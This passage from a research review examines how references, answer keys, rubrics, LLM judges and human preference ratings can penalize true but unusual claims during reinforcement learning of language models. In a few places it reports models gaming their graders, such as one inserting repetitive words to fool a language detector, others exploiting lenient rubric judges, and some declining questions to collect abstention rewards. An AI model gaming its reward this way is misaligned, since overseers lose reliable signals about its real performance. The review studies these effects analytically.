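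Of these 862 additions, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. Scoring the true claims +1 and the others −1 gives an average of about +0.02, compared with −0.92 for the answers outside the majority in the mathematics example. Deleting every addition would remove about as many true claims as false or unconfirmable ones, so the argument that unusual claims are mostly errors does not apply here.

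Training the model to match reference summaries seems to have encouraged these additions. Journalists wrote those summaries and often included background that the article did not state. Cao and colleagues trace much of the model's outside knowledge to them. A reward for staying close to the article would have discouraged the same facts, so whether a grader marks down an unusual but true detail depends on which text it treats as the standard.

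The researchers also built a detector to separate true additions from false ones. It compares how probable a name or number is with and without the article. If the article hardly raises that probability, the addition is more likely to be false. They then trained a summarizer on the journalists' summaries with a penalty for any item the detector classified as false. According to the same detector, the share of true items rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, and true items from outside the article rose from 21.4 to 24.0 percent of all items. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell slightly from 45.1 to 44.6.

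Using the same detector for training and testing inflates the result, although two other measures of faithfulness to the article also improved slightly. The detector relies on probabilities from language models, so it can mistake a true fact that those models never learned for an invention. It can recognize Juncker's title as true more easily than a fact only a specialist knows.

### Is an omitted detail worth mentioning?

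Defenders of references can object that a caption is not supposed to list everything true about a picture. Someone describing a photograph of cyclists may choose to leave out the paving stones, windows and clouds. For two of their datasets, Vedantam and colleagues asked annotators to capture the main aspects of the scene and write descriptions that others would also be likely to give, and discouraged "overly descriptive sentences". On this view, the references reflect relevance as well as truth, so a model that learns to omit the blue sign has learned to write a good caption.

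The same annotators were told that a good description should help someone pick the image out from similar ones. That goal favors unusual details and conflicts with writing what anyone else would write. Annotators seem to pursue it even without being told to. Luo and colleagues note that the people who wrote the COCO captions had not seen the similar photographs, yet their captions identified the right picture far more often than any model's.

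Irrelevance is a good reason to give a detail no credit, as recall does. It is a weaker reason to subtract points, and no reason to subtract more for a rare word than for a common one. A "woodcock" in the corner of a photograph is at least as relevant as a "bird" in the same place, but CIDEr subtracts more for "woodcock" when neither word is in the references.

Relevance also depends on the task. Dhingra and colleagues told their judges to mark down any information from outside the table, "even if it is true/valuable information". By contrast, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports no consensus among researchers on whether summaries may add true background knowledge, and argues that they may if it makes the summary better. A reader who has never heard of Juncker has reason to want his full title, while one who wants to know only what the article says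 has reason to object to it. A reference either includes such details or leaves them out, and a reward based on it applies that choice to every reader.

### Similarity rewards today

Most of these captioning models were small networks trained on one collection of short captions. Their results show the direction of the effect, but they are a poor guide to its size in a modern chatbot. CIDEr is still in use. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) describes it as the reward in Rennie and colleagues' method, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents it as a score that captures importance and accuracy.

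Chang and colleagues ran the best recent test of a similarity reward on general requests, training chatbots on BLEU. Their results give some support to the view that agreement filters out error. They scored the answers with an automatic fact-checking measure that rises with both the share and the number of supported claims, up to a typical length. The model trained on BLEU scored higher than models trained on human preferences or demonstrations on two of three sets of questions, and about the same on the third. It also scored 66.7 on creative tasks, close to the preference-trained model's 67.2. Random rewards barely changed the model, so most of the improvement came from the references.

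BLEU penalizes a single extra fact less than CIDEr does. It counts every n-gram equally, so an unmatched rare word lowers the score no more than an unmatched common one. Suppose a 200-word reply gains a 10-word sentence about morning light that matches nothing in the reference. If the reference is also 200 words long, BLEU falls by about 5 percent, for example from 0.18 to 0.17. If the reference has 250 words, BLEU rises by about 1 percent, because the added sentence reduces the penalty for being too short. A made-up sentence of the same length that also matched nothing would have the same effect.

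A 5 percent loss can still matter because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, but replies usually differ in many other ways that affect BLEU more. Chang and colleagues did not track whether the models dropped true claims that were missing from the references. A model could add well-known facts, drop some obscure ones, and still improve on their fact-checking measure.

Some changes in the trained models did not come from matching references. One model began 27 percent of its replies with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1 percent of the references did. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a tendency the model already had.

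BLEU gives full credit to an n-gram that occurs in any reference, so adding references lets it credit more details. CIDEr averages over the references, so the blue sign may still get little credit if only one of five annotators mentions it. With five references from different language models, BLEU agreed with users' choices between two replies 74.2 percent of the time, close to the 76.7 percent of a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A chatbot trained with five references also beat most of those trained with one. But all five language models may leave out the same fact, and BLEU would still count it as unmatched text.

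## Do answer keys and rubrics reject correct answers?

A rule-based program can reject many correct answers even to mathematics problems, which should be easier to grade than captions because the grader only has to compare two short answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model with 7 billion parameters answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. They graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program common in reinforcement learning, which marked about 226,000 properly formatted answers as wrong. Two other language models then compared each of these with the answer key and agreed that 38.5 percent were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found only one mistake.

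That 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10 percent of the right ones, it rejects 280 answers, of which 80, or 29 percent, are right. The false negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, is only 10 percent. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of grading errors and report that rule-based checkers accept, on average, 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent in general science.

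### Why graders reject correct answers

Correct answers fail for different reasons, and researchers have counted some of these much more thoroughly than others.

| Reason for the rejection | Example | Available counts |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording or notation | The key gives an interval and the model writes "k < −5" | Tens of thousands of cases in mathematics |
| Added detail | The model writes "Dr. Socrates (1935)" and the key has no year | None separate from wording |
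| Wrong, incomplete or outdated key | The 1982 test question about the rolling circle | Expert reviews of small question sets, none for outdated keys |
| A truth that the key's author did not know | The model avoids an error in a specialist's own calculation | None separate from wrong keys |

Almost all the cases Xu and colleagues counted belong in the first row. The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer, such as "odd" where the key had "any odd number of participants". Formatting and notation came next. One category covers explanatory text around an answer, but the examples add no facts. The two language models judged each answer by comparing it with the key, so a correct answer would normally still have failed if the key was wrong. Only three questions with wrong keys turned up along the way. The 38.5 percent is therefore good evidence of clumsy comparison but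 very little evidence about unusual truths.

Faulty keys are easier to see in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty and graduate researchers to review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed on every attempt. The reviewers looked at 152 cases from three question sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, and found the model at fault in 4. In many of the others, the grading program failed to recognize that the model's answer matched the key. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and received no credit because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

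On UGPhysics, which already uses a language model in grading to catch such cases, the reviewers traced 18 of 22 failures to the question or its key and only 3 to the grader. A better grader thus removes most of the wording problem but doesn't fix faulty questions or keys. On a set about condensed matter theory, the experts repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent with the same grader. However, Ansari and colleagues put wrong keys in the same category as ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so these figures overstate the number of wrong keys.

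Gupta and Joshi mention a research team that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to build a deliberately bad training set. Of those answers, 16.4 percent were correct but had been rejected because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

All these reviews depend on someone who can tell that the answer is right, which becomes difficult when the model goes beyond what the key's author worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, got the right final answer on 49. The researchers conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions did not specify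 a convention, so the researchers widened the key to accept the models' choices.

An automatic reward is given without such a second look, so a correct answer that followed a different convention could get a 0. But the two questions were ambiguous, and neither involved a fact that the specialists did not know. If a specialist's solution had contained an error, the answer key would have contained it too, and a model that avoided the error would have received no credit until someone redid the calculation.

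A faulty answer key also matters more as the model improves, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually right. Suppose 4 percent of the key's entries are wrong and the model's own mistakes never match them. If the model solves half the problems, about 4 percent of the answers marked wrong are right. If it solves 98 percent, the figure is 66 percent, so the same key would mostly penalize correct answers.

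### Judges that overrule the key

Many developers now use a language model as the grader, or *judge*. A judge recognizes paraphrases, but it also has its own beliefs about the answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade strictly against the new key. Half the answers they graded matched the key, so a judge that followed this instruction would have scored the same as with the original answers.

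On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original key in 98.5 percent of its decisions, but in only 49.8 percent when the key contained an unrelated answer. Larger models were not reliably better. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with GPT-5 falling only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The judges typically failed by rejecting an answer that matched the key exactly. When Lee and colleagues instead used the judge's own mistaken belief as the new key, the drop almost disappeared, which shows that the judges could follow a key when they agreed with it.

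The substituted keys were false, so most of what the judges rejected was false too. But the same behavior would be a problem for facts newer than a judge's training data. If a country moves its capital, a judge may reject the new one even after the key has been updated to list it.

Ignoring the key can also lead a judge to accept a correct answer, when the key is wrong and the judge's own knowledge is right. Lee and colleagues still count this as an error because they were measuring whether judges follow the key. Ignoring the key is less likely to help with unusual facts, because a fact obscure enough to be missing from the key is often missing from the judge's knowledge too.

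Without an answer key, a judge that doesn't know the answer is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven judges graded worse on questions they answered wrongly themselves. Much of the difference arises because the answers they graded on those questions were also wrong more often. All eleven called too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

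Hard questions may be an exception. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without an answer key that rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

### What a wrong rejection does to training

Xu and colleagues measured these errors during reinforcement learning. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight answers per problem. By the end, Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer on about half the problems.

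Early in training, the program marked every answer wrong on about 50 percent of the problems, while the two language models did so on only 35 percent. On the roughly 15 percent where only the program rejected every answer, the model being trained learned nothing from its correct answers, because the whole group got a 0.

The researchers trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that the program rejected. On a test of hard-to-grade problems, accuracy after training rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent for one of the models. Its average over four tests rose less, from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. The researchers had chosen training problems on which the program was known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary set of problems.

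In a further run, the same model trained only on problems with easily checked answers and scored just 53.0 percent on the hard-to-grade test. Developers often leave out problems that a program can't grade reliably. This narrows what a model learns, but it wouldn't appear in a count of false negatives because no answer is rejected.

#### An error model

Gupta and Joshi set out a simple model of how grading errors affect the reward. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and n the probability that it rejects a correct one. The average reward is then

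average reward = p + (1 − p − n) × r

GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant p drops out. What remains is the factor J = 1 − p − n, which measures how much better a correct answer does than a wrong one. A grader that rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.9, so the model still learns in the right direction, only a little more slowly. At J = 0 there is nothing to learn from, and below 0 the reward favors wrong answers. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect but not its direction.)

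Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, a Qwen model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after its trainers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

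The formula assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, but with an answer key the risk depends on the kind of answer. Suppose the key always accepts 95 percent of a model's correct answers and always rejects the other 5 percent because they are of a different kind. Across all correct answers, n is 0.05 and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But for the rejected kind alone, n is 1 and J is 0. Those answers always get the same reward as mistakes, so training makes them rarer too.

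A wrong answer key can be worse than an incomplete one. If a model sometimes gives the correct answer and otherwise gives the wrong one in the key, the grader always rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one. J is then −1, and every update on that question moves the model towards the wrong answer.

#### Delay, or successful suppression

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent grading errors affect models learning to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate grader, the two models improved from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. In one run, the researchers made the grader reject any correct answer that contained a common formatting mark for equations. The models stopped using the mark and eventually became about as accurate as they had with the accurate grader.

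In a more extreme run, the grader rejected every answer written in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models progressed more slowly, but neither collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues call this pattern a delay because accuracy recovers. It can also be read as suppression. Accuracy recovered because the models stopped producing what the grader rejected, even when it rejected everything written in English. Switching to Chinese did not harm their arithmetic, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the language.

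Translating or rephrasing a fact doesn't help if the grader rejects it in every form. If the key lacks fact D, the advice about morning light, the model can earn the reward only by saying something else. Egashira and colleagues also note that when a grader rejects every answer in some subject, training there can at best level off, because the model gets no useful signal.

Random and consistent rejection also differ most here. If a grader randomly rejects a correct answer one time in five, that answer still earns 0.8 on average, far more than a mistake. If the grader rejects every answer that isn't in the key, its errors all go in the same direction, so adding more questions doesn't average them out. Once a model has adapted to this rule, the grader's false negative rate also looks low, because the model no longer gives the correct answers that the grader would reject.

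Wrongly accepting answers did more visible damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiment, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent when the grader accepted anything that contained the word "python", compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate grader. This gives developers a reason to prefer a strict grader for sums, where the answer key is complete and strictness seems only to take more time. It doesn't show that strictness is safe when the key is incomplete, because the tests could not have detected the loss of a true answer that the key did not contain.

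### Why strict rewards shorten long answers

A model that writes several sentences can also satisfy a strict grader by writing fewer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from passages found by a search. A program estimates whether the passages support each sentence, and the reward is the share of sentences it judges supported. This is called a *grounding* or faithfulness reward. The passages act as the reference, so a true sentence they don't support lowers the score as much as an invented one.

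Training a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters raised this reward from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, measured for these long answers by searching the text for the key's short answers, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The share of words copied directly from the passages rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent.

Copying pays because the passages almost always support their own sentences. Before training, sentences that the model wrote in its own words were 3.7 times as likely to be unsupported. If a is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, b the share of copied sentences that do, and c the proportion of sentences that are copies, then

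reward = a + c × (b − a)

For example, if a = 0.80 and b = 0.95, a model that goes from copying nothing to copying everything raises its reward from 0.80 to 0.95, but what it writes itself is no more reliable.

The fall in exact match meets the definition of suppression. After training, the model left out facts it had previously included, and those facts were in the answer key, so they were true and relevant. But they were not especially unusual. A reward for precision alone seems to discourage facts of all kinds, especially those missing from the sources.

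Pham and colleagues tried two standard remedies. A drift penalty held copying near its original level and limited the loss, with answers of 60 words and an exact-match score of 41.8. However, the refusal rate rose from 6.1 to 14.7 percent. A penalty on copying led the model to decline 64.5 percent of questions.

Their own method gives credit only to a sentence that the model did not copy, that says more than the question did, and that the passages support. It also compares each sentence with other sentences instead of giving a whole answer one score. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the sentences the models wrote themselves typically included 38 percent fewer unsupported claims and 46 percent more supported ones. The method therefore removes much of the pressure to say less, but it still gives no credit for a true statement that the passages don't contain.

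In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter reward, which gives 1 to an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 to any other. If each sentence has a 95 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the average reward is 0.95 for a one-sentence answer, 0.60 for ten sentences and 0.36 for twenty. Adding a true sentence lowers the expected reward unless the model is certain the grader will accept it. Under this reward, one model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

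Some rewards give points for declining to answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five published methods for making models more accurate. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Leaving aside its other terms, a model with probability q of matching the key expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 points if it answers, which is more than it gets for declining only if q is above two thirds.

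That threshold discourages guessing, as intended. But q is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, not the chance that the answer is true. A model that has learned that answer keys tend to omit a kind of fact would score better by declining to state one, even when fully confident. The published KnowRL model declines most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. FAITH, another of the five methods, used short answer keys in training. Its model often gave one-word answers when Amatya and colleagues prompted it for long ones.

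### Why other rewards lengthen them

Rubrics usually give too much credit rather than too little, because they mostly reward an answer for what it contains. Graders also rarely miss a point that an answer contains. On science questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly gave credit for a rubric line in 19.8 percent of its decisions and wrongly denied credit in 4.4 percent. For a stronger judge, the rates were 5.5 and 2.4 percent.

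Models learn to exploit this leniency. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and examined the rubric lines for which the model was newly credited. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39 percent of these new credits at first and 65 percent by the end. In many cases, the rubric required two things and the answer contained only one. When the model was trained with a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

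Using a strong judge in training did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on rubric lines that checked whether something was present. It got worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. This is expected from a reward that ignores claims outside the rubric.

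Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 4,000 prompts and changing only the reward.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Grounding, rubric and a small term for relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

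Rewarding grounding alone had the same effect on a second model, with 8 billion parameters. Its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and its rubric coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163. The combined reward improved both support and coverage in both models. It adds the scores, so an answer with one unsupported sentence loses half of the available points rather than all of them.

Two different language models drafted the rubrics, and a third merged their lists so that a fact omitted by one could still be included. This makes a missing fact less likely, but both models could omit the same one. Wang and colleagues also didn't check whether the additional claims included facts missing from the rubrics. The results show how much the tested models wrote, but are only indirect evidence of whether their answers kept unusual but true information.

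A third option is to count supported claims without listing them in advance. FactGRPO, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, searches for evidence on each claim and bases much of its reward on

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

One supported claim on its own earns 0.5 and nine earn 0.9, so the formula rewards detail whether or not it answers the question. In the reproduction, 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. The problem also affects accuracy tests, many of which count claims in a similar way. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the measured precision of every model that wrote long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points.

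Fact D shows why these rewards favor different answers. The table starts with an answer that gives facts A, B and C, one per sentence, each supported. It then adds either the advice about morning light, when the sources don't mention light, or a well-supported remark that doesn't help anyone sleep.

| Reward | A, B, C | With D, absent from the sources | With an irrelevant but supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
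| Share of supported sentences | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing support | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rubric with lines for A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim count, as in FactGRPO | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An invented fact would score the same as D in every row. Of these rewards, only the claim count encourages additions, and it scores the useless remark above the useful fact. If the sources do mention morning light, D moves to the last column, and the claim count rewards it. The grader's sources therefore matter as much as the formula. A search of the whole web would easily find support for D, while five passages about caffeine would not contain any.

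The results fit this arithmetic reasonably well. Rewards that penalize unlisted claims made answers shorter, and a rubric that ignores them made answers longer and less reliable. The claim count is weaker evidence, because supported claims fell slightly in the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography. Their reproduction used only a tenth of the original amount of training.

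### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can only credit what its writers thought of before training began. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research arguing that such rubrics also miss new kinds of behavior that appear as a model changes. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search the web and write up what it finds. It instead uses rubrics that evolve during training, so that they can credit new findings.

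Adding one line to a rubric can change whether training favors a fact. With rubric lines for facts A, B and C, an answer that gives those three facts and an answer that also gives D, morning light, both score 1. In a group of just these two answers, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about D. If the rubric has a fourth line of equal weight for D, the shorter answer scores 0.75 and the longer one still scores 1. Their advantages become −1 and +1, and training makes the answer with D more likely.

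This can happen only if the model mentions morning light in at least one sampled answer. Whoever writes the new rubric line must also recognize the claim as true and relevant. Otherwise, they could just as easily add a line for a made-up herbal remedy, and the rubric would then reward answers that mention it.

*DR Tulu* partly protects against this by instructing the model to support every non-trivial claim with evidence from its searches and to mark the exact words that each source supports. A grader can then check claims it did not already know, so the reward can cover published information that the rubric's original writers did not have. That would include the morning light example, but someone would still have to do the calculation to check a result that no page yet contains, like the unpublished ones that Chandra and colleagues collected.

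## Do human raters prefer familiar answers when correctness is equal?

A rater comparing two chatbot replies can choose the one that includes the advice about morning light because they find it useful, even if nobody listed that fact in advance. Training on human preferences could therefore suppress unusual truths less than training on references or rubrics does. That depends on which reply raters choose when both seem correct, and on whether they can tell that an unfamiliar claim is true.

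### An estimate of typicality bias

Psychologists have found that people come to like things they meet often, and that text which is easy to process tends to seem truer and better. From such findings, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, predicted that raters would favor conventional text even among equally correct answers. They wrote the reward as

reward = true utility + α × log(base probability) + noise

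The base probability is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, and it is used to measure how typical the text is. The weight α sets how much typicality affects the reward. If α is zero, raters judge only on usefulness. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. The noise is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

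To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the reply rated more helpful was also more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

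These estimates mean that if the words in one reply are on average half as probable as the words in the other, the more predictable reply gets the higher helpfulness rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if typicality didn't matter. Raters clearly lean toward the more typical reply, but they still often favor the less typical one. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

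In a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the two replies in a pair could differ in correctness and because GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the datasets.

Raters may also prefer predictable text because it is better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective and that making a model's output more random increases incoherence more reliably than novelty. Two replies with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or organization.

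An experiment on jargon suggests that some of the bias is reasonable. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model write pairs of replies that differed mainly in how much technical language they used. A majority of raters preferred the jargon-heavy reply in only 20.9 percent of pairs. Choosing familiar words over unfamiliar ones loses no information if both replies say the same thing. The HelpSteer estimate can't separate this preference for readable wording from a preference for familiar content.

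### How a slight preference narrows a model

The optimum under a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). If the starting model also supplies the measure of typicality, the typicality term becomes another power of the same probability, because exp(α × log p / β) equals p raised to the power α/β. The result is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true utility / β)

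For two equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so only the exponent matters. If a model initially gives the typical answer over the unusual one by 9 to 1, those odds would stay the same without the bias. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 81 to 1, so the unusual answer falls from 10 percent of the outputs to about 1.2 percent. If α is twice β, the odds become 729 to 1.

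An unusual answer can make up for this by being better. It needs extra utility of α × log 9 to stay at 9 to 1, and (α + β) × log 9 to become as common as the typical answer. If α and β are both 0.1, these come to 0.22 and 0.44. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn choices between replies into scores, raters without the bias would have to choose the unusual answer 55 percent of the time for it to keep its share, so one that is only slightly better still becomes rarer. They would have to choose it 61 percent of the time for it to become as common as the typical answer.

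The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 don't apply directly to the formula for a long reply, because they describe the effect of the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The difference matters for fact D, the advice about morning light. Suppose a 200-token reply replaces ten tokens of stock advice with ten about morning light, each half as probable. The average log-probability falls by about 0.035, so the reward falls by only about 0.02, and raters would choose the stock version 50.5 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimum lowers the odds of the version with morning light by 18 percent.

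The measured bias therefore penalizes a reply that is unusual throughout much more than a conventional reply with one unusual fact. Single-token answers are the opposite extreme, because their average and total are the same. If the HelpSteer estimate applied to them, the exponent with β = 0.1 would be 6.7.

Even a small bias can matter if raters share it. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this with simulated annotators with planted biases, and with real ratings that favored certain lengths and formats. Models trained on these preferences learned the bias in every setting, and a correction proposed in the same paper removed most of it. But a bias against unfamiliar truths is harder to measure than a length bias, which a developer can measure by counting tokens, because it requires someone who knows which unfamiliar claims are true.

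### When raters don't recognize a truth

Comparing only replies with equal correctness ratings leaves out the most important case for this question, in which raters mark a true but unfamiliar claim as less correct. For example, a rater who has never heard that morning light helps people sleep may give a reply that mentions it a lower correctness rating, which would exclude that pair from the 6,874. The formula would count this penalty as lower "true utility", not as an effect of typicality, so unusual truths could score lower even if α were zero.

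How often they lose depends on how many raters recognize them. Suppose that raters who know fact D is true choose the reply containing it 60 percent of the time, and that those who think it false choose it 20 percent of the time. The reply wins more than half of all comparisons only if more than 75 percent of raters know the fact. (These figures are invented, but the threshold will be high whenever a suspected error costs more than a useful addition gains.)

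*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, describes 13 statements that workers rated as more true or more false than they were, often because they went by how plausible the statements sounded. Some workers doubted a true statement that nobody had suggested canceling Mardi Gras. Others treated a false claim, that church services would not resume until everyone was vaccinated, as an exaggeration. Even after finding articles that called a statement false, some workers gave it an intermediate rating. These workers only had to judge whether single statements were true, so someone comparing two long replies may check less.

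Raters may also have no real opinion about whether a reply should include an extra fact. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts material by whether annotators could plausibly hold stable preferences about it. One example is factual information about geocaching, a treasure-hunting game. People might want more or less detail, but they rarely feel strongly about it. Raters who compare two such replies still produce a label, and familiarity or layout can decide which reply they choose.

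#### Agreement with what people already believe

Raters might also reward a reply for confirming their beliefs. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested something close to this, using 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". For each question, they compared a neutral reply with one rewritten to be more agreeable. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, so they showed no general preference for flattery. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

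This result is weak evidence about beliefs, though, because the raters weren't the people who had expressed the opinion, and many may not have shared it. The rewriting also changed the tone by validating the user's view and echoing their words. It was not designed to replace a true claim with a false one.

A direct test would ask raters to choose between a true but counterintuitive claim and a familiar false one, in replies of equal length and style. For example, one reply could give Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania and the other Philadelphia. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the strength of raters' bias against counterintuitive truths remains unknown.

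The study with the closest design, *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), used images. Six annotators saw 900 descriptions, each with one image that matched and another chosen to mislead. The researchers told them to judge only how well each image fit the description. The annotators could check this by looking at the images, but a rater who is unsure of the capital of Pennsylvania can't find the answer by studying two replies.

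### What a reward model learns from the ratings

Raters' choices usually reach the trained model through a reward model, which can favor qualities that the raters did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this with vague answers. They had GPT-4o write two replies of similar length to each of 100 questions about language technology research. One reply made a few specific claims in some depth, while the other covered many aspects superficially. Because the questions required expertise, three of the researchers judged the replies themselves.

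Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the majority of experts on more than half the pairs. In one example, the experts chose a reply that discussed specific models and methods for generating clarification questions, while the reward model chose a broad list of headings such as applications and challenges. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so they may attract fewer penalties in the training data. A skeptical rater can object to a specific claim even when it is true.

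Further training can reduce the problem. When the researchers added 1,000 pairs in which the vague reply was marked as worse, disagreement with the experts fell by about 23 percentage points. Such pairs teach a reward model to prefer specific text in general, without teaching it which specific claims are true.

Learned graders can also be biased toward specific or technical language. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for concrete details, including numbers and complex terms, among the biases of language models used as judges. The reward models that favored vague answers also favored jargon more than people did, choosing it in 47.5 percent of pairs. Learned graders can thus reward the appearance of expertise as readily as vagueness, and neither shows whether an unusual claim is correct.

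Averaging ratings creates a different problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores tracked the averages less well when raters disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality. The researchers argue that reward models score equally good answers differently, so training overvalues one of them.

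Part of that drop is expected for statistical reasons. When replies have nearly equal average ratings, a reward model has little variation to track, and averages are less precise when raters disagree. A weak correlation also doesn't show whether the reward models overvalue typical replies or unusual ones. The requests had no single right answer, so most of the disagreement was probably about taste.

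Raters may disagree about a fact because some of them know it and others don't. Averaging their scores treats this like any other disagreement. If five of 25 raters know that morning light helps and the other 20 mark it as a mistake, a reply that says so gets a low average score, and a reward model that reproduces the average perfectly will learn to mark it down.

### Unsaid, but not erased

*Mode collapse* is the tendency of a model to keep giving the same few outputs. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called *verbalized sampling*, which requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always gives its most typical joke when asked for one then has to give less typical ones too.

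They tested this on Tulu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training. They scored diversity by how much the outputs differed in meaning. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell from 22.5 percent in the base model to 5.3 percent after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it was about 15 percent. They calculated that the method recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with about 24 percent for the ordinary prompt. Asking for probabilities doesn't add new jokes or stories to a model, so much of the variety must have survived training. The remaining third may have been lost, or the prompt may not have elicited it.

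The researchers also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. With an ordinary prompt, it said "California" 95 times out of 100 and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it said "California" 5 times out of 100 and named 20 states in total, leaving 30 unmentioned. Those 100 answers came from five requests for 20 answers each, and listing the same 20 states every time would give exactly these figures. In another test, when the prompt asked for all possible answers, the model gave 50.

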